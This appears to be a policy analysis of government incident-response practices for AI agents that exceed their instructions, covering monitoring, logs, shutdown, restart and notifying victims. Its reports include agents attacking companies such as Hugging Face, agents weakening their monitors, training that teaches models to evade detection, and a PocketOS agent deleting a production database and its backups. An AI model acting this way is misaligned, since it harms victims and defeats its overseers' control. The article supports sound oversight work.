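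To detect agents that exceed their instructions, the developer first has to define what each agent may do. It can then monitor the agent's actions and place decoys where no agent should go, so that any contact with one raises an alarm. Agents should have no access to the monitoring software or its logs. The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems look for weaknesses in the controls, but using AI systems only where they could not harm critical systems if they strayed from the task.

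### Preserving the evidence

After an incident, the developer should keep the model, copies saved during training, the test environment, and records of network traffic, each agent's steps, and actions that the software rejected. Rejected actions may leave no trace on anyone else's systems, but records of them can show investigators what the agent tried before it succeeded.

The agencies want tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did. Parnes recommends relying on the logs of the system the agent entered, because the agent did not write them. He notes that agents have weakened their monitors before.

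Reading the records can take a long time. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 29 forty-hour weeks. Investigators will probably have to use AI to search this much material, but a model closely related to the agent may make the same mistakes. The agencies advise having people verify the key facts and using models from a different family to check the findings.

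Keeping this much information may also conflict with privacy and deletion rules, and the National Law Review recommends settling any conflict before an incident. The agencies also do not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A company's lawyers may want to run the investigation so that its findings stay private, but the agencies want victims to receive timelines and transcripts. Separating the factual records from the lawyers' assessment of liability would make it easier to serve both aims.

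### Deciding when to shut agents down

The agencies recommend automatically stopping the affected runs and pausing similar agents while the developer checks whether they were involved or have the same weakness. Developers should decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown. According to The Vanguard USA, the triggers should include unintended activity, a failed control, and a monitor that has stopped working or shows signs of tampering. A broken monitor is a good reason to stop even if no agent appears to have misbehaved, because any misbehavior would go unseen.

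Agents often act too quickly for a person to approve each shutdown. BeyondTrust, a security company, found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. Participants in NIST's May workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

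False alarms can make automatic shutdown disruptive. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags any given agent on 0.1% of days, independently of the others. A test with 1,200 agents would then have at least one false alarm on about 70% of days (1 − 0.999^1200). A developer that paused every agent each time could hardly finish a long test, and its staff might start ignoring the alarms. The developer could instead pause one agent after a weak signal and the whole group only after a strong one, but then it might miss the first signs of a coordinated attack.

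A shutdown can also destroy evidence. The agencies recommend single-use computing environments, which developers discard after each task so that nothing an agent leaves behind can affect the next task. If the software discards the environment as soon as an alarm sounds, investigators lose the best record of what happened. The developer has to design the shutdown to cut the agent's connections first and then save a copy of the environment.

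Stopping the agent does not remove what it left elsewhere. The developer should revoke any credentials the agent obtained, rebuild the affected environments, and look for hidden code or communication channels. Parnes points out that the developer can revoke only the credentials it controls, so victims have to cancel any access the agent obtained to their systems.

In October, OpenCode, a service for AI coding agents, told some users that their access keys for other AI providers had been exposed. Lebanon24 writes that some of them reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in a single night. Only the account holder can cancel an exposed key, through the provider that issued it, and they may not know about the leak.

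### Conditions for restarting

Before agents resume work, the agencies want the developer to rebuild the system from versions it has verified and to fix or report any vulnerability the agents exploited. The developer should also confirm that the monitoring, logging, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanism all work. Someone then has to record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

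The developer should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions to see where the new controls stop them. This is a useful minimum, but a capable agent may try a different route next time, so the developer still has to look for routes the agent did not take.

A period without incidents is weak evidence that the repair worked. At a rate of six incidents in about 141,000 evaluations, the developer could easily run several thousand evaluations without seeing another incident, even if the repair had achieved nothing. It would need about 70,000 independent evaluations with no incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, so testing the controls directly is much quicker.

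Incidents during training need extra care because the model may learn from them. If an agent broke a rule to finish its task and the training software rewarded the result, the model could become more likely to break the rule again. Punishing only the violations that a monitor catches could instead teach the model to avoid detection. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", a repair that neither reinforces the behavior nor makes it harder to detect. No test described in the practices can guarantee that a repair meets both conditions, so choosing one depends partly on judgment.

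Senior leaders make the final decision and should restart the agents only if they are satisfied with the risk. That makes someone accountable, but it leaves the decision with people who may lose money or fall behind competitors while the agents are idle. Outside evaluators could provide a check if they had the authority to publish their disagreement.

### Telling victims and the government

The agencies want developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including organizations it passed through on the way to its target. Developers should also give the victims' incident responders a timeline and transcripts. These could save a victim weeks of work, because its own logs may show which files an agent opened but not what the agent was looking for.

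Prompt notice matters because logs that could serve as evidence are eventually deleted. Organizations typically keep logs for about 90 days, according to Parnes. If Services Australia had followed that practice, it would have had six days left to save its records when OpenAI contacted it. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Logs kept for 90 days would have been gone by then. The National Law Review's summary of the practices gives no fixed number of days for notifying victims.

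Developers should first meet any legal reporting duties, including those to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. The agencies then invite them to voluntarily share more information with CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports cover both incidents and near-misses, and should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. A standard break-in report might identify the stolen password but omit that an AI agent decided to use it.

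Voluntary reports, like formal incident reports, go to government bodies after particular events, but their main purpose is learning. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the May workshop, described learning as an aim of information sharing.

CAISI is a reasonable choice to receive incident reports. NIST describes the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, so developers already know its staff. A company may also speak more freely to a center that cannot fine it. But CAISI depends on the same companies' cooperation to test their models, which could make it reluctant to press them for details. The October practices also ask developers to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, which would make it harder for a company and its government partners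 to keep an incident to themselves.

### Does a voluntary document change anything?

A developer can ignore the practices without breaking any law, and companies with the weakest controls may have the most reason not to disclose cases. Roughly 30 cases have been disclosed, while Parnes estimates that there were more than 80. This suggests that voluntary disclosure could be missing many cases, though the higher figure is one person's count.

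The best argument for a voluntary document is that agencies can publish it quickly. The agencies published theirs about three months after the Hugging Face attack, whereas the reporting rule for critical infrastructure that Congress ordered in 2022 is still not in force. Agencies can also revise advice more easily than a rule as they learn what works.

Voluntary practices may also have indirect legal effects. In the National Law Review, the lawyer Frances Green predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company took reasonable care, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Green contributes to NIST's AI consortium, so she is not a detached observer. Her prediction is plausible, but it mainly concerns companies whose agents have already harmed someone, and a developer that hides a near-miss is unlikely to be sued over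 it.

Congress could make part of the system mandatory. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The bill would not cover developers that do not sell to the military.

### Too little for victims?

Parnes mainly complains that the agencies wrote the practices for a handful of developers, while none of the victims in 2026 was training or testing an agent when attacked. His company, Mitiga, sells security services to potential victims, but the complaint is accurate. The practices cover what a developer should preserve and whom to notify, but give a hospital little help if somebody else's agent breaks in.

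Still, the agencies had good reason to start with developers. Only OpenAI could stop its agents or supply their transcripts, and better controls at one company can protect thousands of others. A victim can also use ordinary intrusion procedures, since it has to find the intruder, close the route it used and restore the affected systems whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent.

Parnes recommends that organizations prepare for these cases by keeping important logs for longer and making it easy for AI developers to find the right contact. He would also require suppliers to give notice of incidents. The security training company SANS asks organizations whether their response plans cover a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. Organizations without a contract with the developer would benefit most from working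 this out early, because the developer has no contractual duty to notify them.

### When nobody knows why the agent acted

An expert at BeyondTrust raises another objection, which Lebanon24 summarized from an article the company sponsored. The expert argues that the distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions is hard to apply because an agent's intent is often unknown when the response begins. Investigators have an account, its permissions and a record of actions, so the expert says they should first ask whose credentials the agent used and determine why it acted later.

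BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in this view, because in June it launched a product that controls what AI agents may do on a company's computers, as it announced in *The Most Powerful Actor on the Endpoint Is No Longer Human* (2026). But the advice is sound for the first hours of an incident. Responders have to cut off the agent's access and save the evidence whatever the cause, and waiting to classify the incident would only give the agent more time.

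The definition also requires less knowledge of motive than the objection implies. Accounts of the Hugging Face attack still differ on the agents' motive. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. According to Lebanon24, MIT Technology Review reported that they were trying to get solutions to problems they could not solve. The attack is a control incident under either explanation, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company.

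Investigators have to rule out an attacker, which can be slow. They may need to search every email, web page and file the agent read for hidden instructions, and a backdoor may leave no visible sign. A developer could call the event a suspected control incident until the search is complete. It should not wait for the search to finish before reporting, because that could repeat the delays of 2026.

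BeyondTrust and Parnes disagree about how well the agencies handled credentials. Parnes criticizes the agencies for leaving user identities and access tokens out of the layers that developers should monitor. BeyondTrust's expert considers identity the strongest part of the document, even though the word rarely appears. The agencies recommend limiting and revoking credentials, and refer to a separate NIST report on protecting identity tokens. But Parnes is right about monitoring, because an agent that uses a valid token may look like an authorized user on the network.

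### Agents already at work

Most organizations encounter agents after release, when they connect them to email, databases and payment systems. In May, an agent at PocketOS, a software provider for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's entire production database and its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive said the agent was allowed to run any deletion command without asking anyone.

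This would probably be a control incident if the company had expected the agent to leave its database alone, since the limit may be implicit. Much of the October advice would not have helped PocketOS, because a customer usually cannot preserve the model's weights or change how the developer trains it. But PocketOS could have withheld the permission to delete and kept a backup the agent could not reach.

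David Soto, the security chief at Trellix, which sells security products, told IT Brew that the government's current efforts were "barely starting". He wanted it to rewrite existing policies to explain how they apply to agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that IT Brew cites, 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident related to agents. That figure does not show how many of the incidents were control incidents, but it suggests that failures outside the laboratory are common.

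The NSA (2026) announced the five-country guidance on adopting agents on 30 April, before the October practices came out, although the National Law Review calls those practices the first government effort on the risks of agents for designers and deployers. Organizations can use the April guidance to decide what an agent may do, and the October practices to plan for the possibility that it exceeds those limits.

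NIST also plans to cover incidents involving autonomous agents when it updates its main incident response guide. Later phases of the October work are less certain to cover agents in everyday use. Parnes expects them to address agentic systems in general, while ExecutiveGov reports that they may address how such systems are trained and evaluated. A focus on training and evaluation would again leave companies like PocketOS to adapt advice written for developers.

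Even a very reliable agent will sometimes fail. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. If that means the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, an agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day at the lower figure and once every 100 days at the higher one. A water utility would need a tested way to stop the agent and undo its work even if its supplier met the stricter standard.
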